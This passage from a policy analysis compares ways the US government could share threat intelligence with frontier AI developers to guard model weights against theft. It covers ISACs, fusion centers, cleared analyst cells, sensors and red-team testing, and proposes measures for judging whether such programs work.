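Under the memorandum, agencies must also end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This matters to any developer that quarrels with the government, as Anthropic did. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for certain reasons, including threat intelligence sharing. A developer that received warnings through such a contract could therefore keep getting them, but only while an agency head agreed.

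The partnerships run through the NSA's AI Security Center, part of the same collaboration center that serves defense contractors. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), reports that in 2025 the AI Security Center was offering contractors threat intelligence and penetration tests and publishing advice on running AI systems securely. The AI Security Center is the closest thing to a working channel for developers, and it predates both June documents.

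The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the AI-ISAC and put DHS in charge of it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the plan covers critical infrastructure companies that use AI, not frontier model developers. In 2026, they were still urging DHS to establish a center that included developers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026), Clayton said the force would report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. Recommendations on how agencies can respond better under their existing powers are to follow.

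Clayton's other job, as director of national intelligence, could be an advantage. It gives him control over access to information about sources and methods, so he could quickly settle a dispute that would otherwise delay a warning for weeks.

But the Force is also considering how to control the companies it might warn. One of its vice chairs heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. The Force is concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026). On November 12 it discussed standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. Developers might hesitate to describe a break-in to officials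 who are deciding how to regulate them.

Experts told Geller (2026), for *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the task force could also have trouble working with infrastructure companies.

### Whom a developer should call

Industry staff told Mitch and colleagues that the number of government contacts was confusing and that the information they received was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. One complained that agencies send too much technical detail that companies can get themselves, and too little analysis to help executives decide how much to spend on security. The RAND study recommends a single lead agency for developers, and suggests that CISA or the NSA may suit intelligence work better than the Commerce Department's AI standards center.

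Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants CISA to handle threat intelligence sharing with AI developers. In August 2026 it proposed adding AI to the 16 existing critical infrastructure sectors, with model weights explicitly included. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), the designation would open the way for developers to receive incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that any attempt to name a lead agency would start a turf war.

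Whichever agency leads, developers would still depend on the NSA for intercepts, the FBI for investigations of employees, and CISA for legal protection when they share information. A lead office would help mainly if it could require the others to answer by a deadline; otherwise it would only give developers another office to contact.

### Five designs compared

Proposals for AI developers fall into roughly five designs. The speeds and costs in the table are rough judgments because nobody has run any of these designs for frontier developers.

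| Design | Who sees what | Likely speed | Cost | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAC for developers | All members see unclassified reports | Hours, or weeks if an agency must first remove secrets | Low | The ISACs for electricity and finance |
| Federal fusion center | Officials see company reports beside classified intelligence; companies see what officials release | Days | High | Fusion centers created after 2001 |
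| Small cleared cell | One or two analysts from each company read classified reports | Hours | Moderate | A center set up by eight American banks in 2016 |
| Sensors on developers' networks | Government analysts see traffic data; the company sees alerts | Minutes for a known indicator, days for anything subtler | High | CRISP |
| Joint threat hunting and testing | A government team sees inside the network; the company sees its findings | Weeks or months for each exercise | High, mostly in skilled people | FBI and CISA teams at hacked companies |

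### An ISAC or a fusion center

An ISAC is the cheapest arrangement to set up. Banerjee and Aarne want agencies to give it profiles of attackers, news of unpatched flaws and alerts about ongoing operations. Developers would contribute incident reports and early signs of campaigns. The Frontier Model Forum already does some of the companies' part, so the main addition would be government participation. Mitch and colleagues suggest saving effort by forming a developers' group inside the existing ISAC for information technology. They also suggest a companion body for chip makers and other suppliers.

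The design needs a long-term renewal of the 2015 sharing act, preferably with definitions that cover attacks on AI. If the design failed, the most likely reason would be that its reports were too general to use. The RAND study cites a 2019 survey in which only 17 percent of security staff who used threat intelligence called ISACs or similar bodies their main source. It also notes that the government has built several sharing platforms that industry barely used, and therefore recommends that developers say what they need before anyone builds another platform.

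A fusion center puts people from several agencies in one place to combine what they know. Hersman proposed one for AI threats in July 2026. She is mostly worried about misuse, especially that a model could one day give serious help with biological weapons. Hacking is common, and defenders already share some information about it, but she argues that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks. IAPS has proposed a similar "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

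Combining information from several agencies could help counter weight theft because the clues may be scattered among them, and each might look harmless alone. For example, the FBI may know about a recruiter, the NSA about a hacked supplier, and the Commerce Department about a front company buying chips to run a large model.

The center would need rules on which officials could use a company's reports and for what purposes. A developer that sent reports to a center outside CISA could also lose the 2015 act's protection from lawsuits. But the larger danger is that a center with too broad a mission would give few warnings despite writing many reports. In 2012 a Senate investigation examined more than a year of reporting from the fusion centers that states and cities had opened after the September 11 attacks. Investigators found that much of the reporting was late or useless, and they found no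 case where it had uncovered a terrorist plot. A center that covered biology, hacking, misuse and theft might have the same problems.

### A small cleared cell

In a cleared cell, each developer sends one or two analysts to work in a government building, where they read classified reports about threats to AI companies. The analysts know their own company's systems, so they can tell an agency whether a vague report is urgent. They can also negotiate on the spot over what they may tell their colleagues.

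Eight of the largest American banks made a similar arrangement in 2016, setting up a joint center to work with the government on the most serious threats to finance. Like frontier AI developers, the banks were few, rich and in competition with one another.

Developers could afford the cell. If six developers each sent two analysts, at $500,000 a year per person with overheads, it would cost $6 million a year, less than a tenth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. With two analysts, each company would usually have one who could answer at night.

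The analysts would need clearances, probably through DHS, and a written agreement on what they may tell colleagues and which steps they may order. They would also need a rule against passing one company's secrets to another. This design fails if the agencies share only material that is safe to show a room of competitors, or if the analysts read important intelligence but can't get permission to use it. These dozen analysts would also be valuable recruitment targets for a foreign intelligence service.

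The cell could benefit from a feedback loop that Mitch and colleagues describe. Intelligence officers write a tearline about a phishing campaign, and a lead agency sends it to the developers. The developers search their systems and report back even if they find nothing. The agency removes the companies' names and returns the results to the intelligence officers, who then give more detail to the developers that found traces. The empty reports matter because they help show where the attackers are focusing, which the agency couldn't learn from sending warnings alone. If five of six developers find nothing, the attackers are probably concentrating on the sixth.

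### Sensors, hunting and testing

With sensors, the government does not have to hand over its secrets, and CRISP's early reports on Volt Typhoon show that sensors can detect a state that hides its intrusions carefully. A developer would want them on the systems that store and load weights, and on the accounts that administer those systems. It would probably refuse to put them where they could capture users' conversations with a model. The law generally allows this monitoring with the company's consent, but the contract should specify what data the government may keep and whether investigators may use it for other purposes.

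Sensors help only if someone analyzes the data they collect. In July 2025, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had to stop examining data from CISA's sensors at infrastructure companies because a funding agreement lapsed, although the sensors kept collecting data.

Joint hunting and testing depend least on good intelligence, because a government team can search a network for intruders or try to break into it without knowing of any plot. Banerjee and Aarne want teams from the intelligence agencies to try to reach developers' training data and computing clusters. The program would begin with one or two volunteer developers and add two or three in the second year. In the third year, participation could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts. The findings would be classified, and other developers would receive the lessons with the names removed. Banerjee and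 Aarne cite as precedent a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team, using only publicly available tools, showed that military networks and critical infrastructure were badly protected.

Government testers can copy a particular state's methods from classified reports and run longer tests, which private testers usually can't do. CISA's team once spent eight months testing a single federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months, according to Mitch and colleagues.

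The government is short of people to test developers' defenses. CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025, and the military's teams have trouble keeping staff. Developers may also fear that a list of their weaknesses will invite regulation. The RAND study suggests starting with open exercises, in which the developer's defenders watch the attack and respond as it happens. A developer would learn less from an open exercise about whether it could catch a real intruder, but it would be more likely to agree to one.

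### Help in exchange for standards

All five designs work better if the developer can act on what it learns, so another question is whether the government should ask for security in return for help. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then drew up three models for AI and a voluntary alternative.

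| Model | What it asks of a developer | What enforces it | Security achieved, in RAND's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Controls at about SL3, and protection against states at about SL3 to SL4, for the largest models | Fines and suspended operations | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Controls that rise with the sensitivity of the data, up to SL5 for secret work | Loss of government business | Medium |
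| Industry certification | Outside audits against standards the industry writes | Public loss of the certificate | Medium to low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Nothing fixed | Market pressure | Low |

Under the government model, Congress would create a regulator, developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours, and NSA or CISA teams might test their defenses. The study's example penalty is at least $10 million for the worst failures, plus perhaps $5 million for each day they continue.

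The RAND study places intelligence sharing and help with staff vetting in the voluntary model, so a developer could receive both without meeting any standard. Feith's compact, by contrast, ties the help to the duties.

The objection to tying threat warnings to security requirements is that the requirements drive companies away. According to the RAND study, overly strict requirements for federal use authorization could deter developers from taking part. The problem could be worse for warnings, because a developer with weak security may be the most likely victim, and withholding a warning about a thief would harm the country as well as the company.

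A sensible compromise would be to attach conditions only to help that takes a lot of resources to provide. Agencies should give urgent warnings to any frontier developer, whatever its security, but they could reserve sensors, long tests and seats in a cleared cell for developers that can use them properly. The conditions could be modest, such as keeping track of every copy of the weights and having someone on call at night with the authority to cut off outgoing traffic. A developer that refused even these conditions would probably waste the help.

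Staff vetting fits the same approach but would be harder to set up. The government could check a few employees against intelligence files and tell the company only whether it had a concern. Chemical plants once had a similar screening service, which flagged at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Mitch and colleagues think background checks without a formal clearance might also cover foreign nationals, but they say this would need new legal authority. Intelligence files can be wrong or out of date, so employees would need a way to challenge the result.

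### What allied governments offer

Some leading AI work happens outside the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian. The British, French and Canadian governments offer useful services, though these are mostly designed for companies in general.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a free service that alerts organizations to signs of trouble on their networks. The Centre also brings in industry staff to work part-time alongside its own, an arrangement that resembles a cleared cell. A branch of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, advises companies on insider threats and foreign attempts to recruit their staff. France's domestic intelligence service briefs companies on economic spying and publishes short accounts of real cases with the names removed.

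Since 2024, Canadian law has allowed the country's intelligence service to share information with companies to help them resist threats. Before that, the service could tell them very little. The power generally excludes personal information about anyone in Canada other than the recipient, so it is much better suited to warnings about methods than to warnings that name an employee.

American developers depend on these services too, because they have offices and staff abroad. An ally may also be the first to see an operation against a developer's American headquarters. By custom, an agency must get an ally's permission before passing on its secret intelligence, which adds another approval to the process. NSPM-11 requires the State Department to develop a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI, but sharing warnings about theft isn't among the stated tasks.

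### A warning about an insider

Suppose American intelligence learns that a foreign service has started paying an engineer at an AI developer. The engineer maintains the software that loads model weights onto servers.

With only an ISAC, the agency can't send the engineer's name, because rival companies would see it and he may be innocent. Instead, it sends members a general notice that foreign services are approaching infrastructure engineers through consulting firms. The developer forwards the notice to its engineers, including him, so he now knows that somebody is watching for people like him. The notice may still prompt an honest colleague to report an approach, but in this case it could easily do more harm than good.

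With a cleared cell, an official asks the developer's analyst to meet an FBI agent in another room, where analysts from other companies can't hear. She tells them that the engineer's team can copy weights with a single approval, which the agency didn't know. They agree on a sentence she may repeat to the head of security: "Require two approvals for that team from tonight." The company applies the rule to the whole team and calls it a planned change. The engineer keeps his job while the FBI investigates.

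The agency might still decide that even a team-wide change would endanger its source, or the analyst might be a friend of the engineer. The company should therefore name a second person the FBI can call instead.

### A warning about a supplier

Suppose the agency learns that a state has broken into a company that writes the firmware (software built into hardware) used to manage servers remotely. The firmware's next update will contain a back door.

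An ISAC handles this quite well, since naming a widely used product reveals little. The agency could approve a short notice within a day, and members would hold back the update. Some would also pass the notice to the companies that run their data centers.

A cell of cleared analysts would reach fewer companies, but the analysts could improve the warning. They might tell the agency that four of the six developers use the product, two of them on machines that hold weights. One analyst might also know that a cloud provider outside the cell installs such updates automatically on Tuesday nights. The agency would then know to warn the provider before the next update. If it warned only the cell, the back door would still reach the weights through the provider.

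A developer would therefore benefit from belonging to both the cell and the ISAC. The cell can handle a secret that concerns one company, and the ISAC can pass warnings to smaller firms. Neither needs a large new agency, and the cell could start with two or three developers.

### How to tell whether it works

Whichever design the government chooses, it should decide how to evaluate the program before the program opens. Four measures would be more informative than the activity counts that the older programs published.

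| Measure | How to count it | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours from knowledge to delivery | From when an analyst links a threat to a developer until someone who can act has a usable warning | Officials may start the clock late |
| Share of warnings new to the recipient | The developer checks its records and reports whether it already knew | Developers may not like to admit they didn't know |
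| Share acted on | The developer changed something within a set time that it wasn't already changing | Companies may make token changes |
| Intrusions found | Intruders discovered because of a warning, and how long they had been inside | A rise may mean more attacks or better searching |

The number of hours means little unless the agency knows how long a thief would need to copy a developer's weights, so each developer should give the agency an estimate.

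A low share of new warnings would be an early sign of trouble. The 2011 pilot for defense contractors would have scored about 4 percent on this measure. If a developers' program did no better after a year, the case for giving it more money would be weak, unless one of its few new warnings had stopped something serious.

The percentages will be unreliable when there are few warnings. If a cell passes on ten serious warnings in a year and developers act on seven, the observed rate is 70 percent, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent. For the first few years, reviewers would learn more by reconstructing each case, including what the agency knew and when, and what the developer did next.

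Staged break-ins could supply better numbers, because a government team would know how many times it had broken in, while nobody knows how many real intruders a developer has missed. With the developer's permission, the team could carry out 20 break-ins and give the defenders realistic warnings about ten of them, chosen at random. If the defenders found eight of those ten and only three of the others, the warnings probably helped, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time. The agency could then repeat the exercise with vaguer or later warnings to find out how vague or late a warning can be and still help.

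Developers and agencies both have reasons to make the results look good, so an outsider should check them. GAO has staff with security clearances who could examine the individual cases, then publish totals that don't identify any company or source. Clayton's report on how agencies handle breach disclosures would be a convenient place to commit the agencies to publishing these figures.
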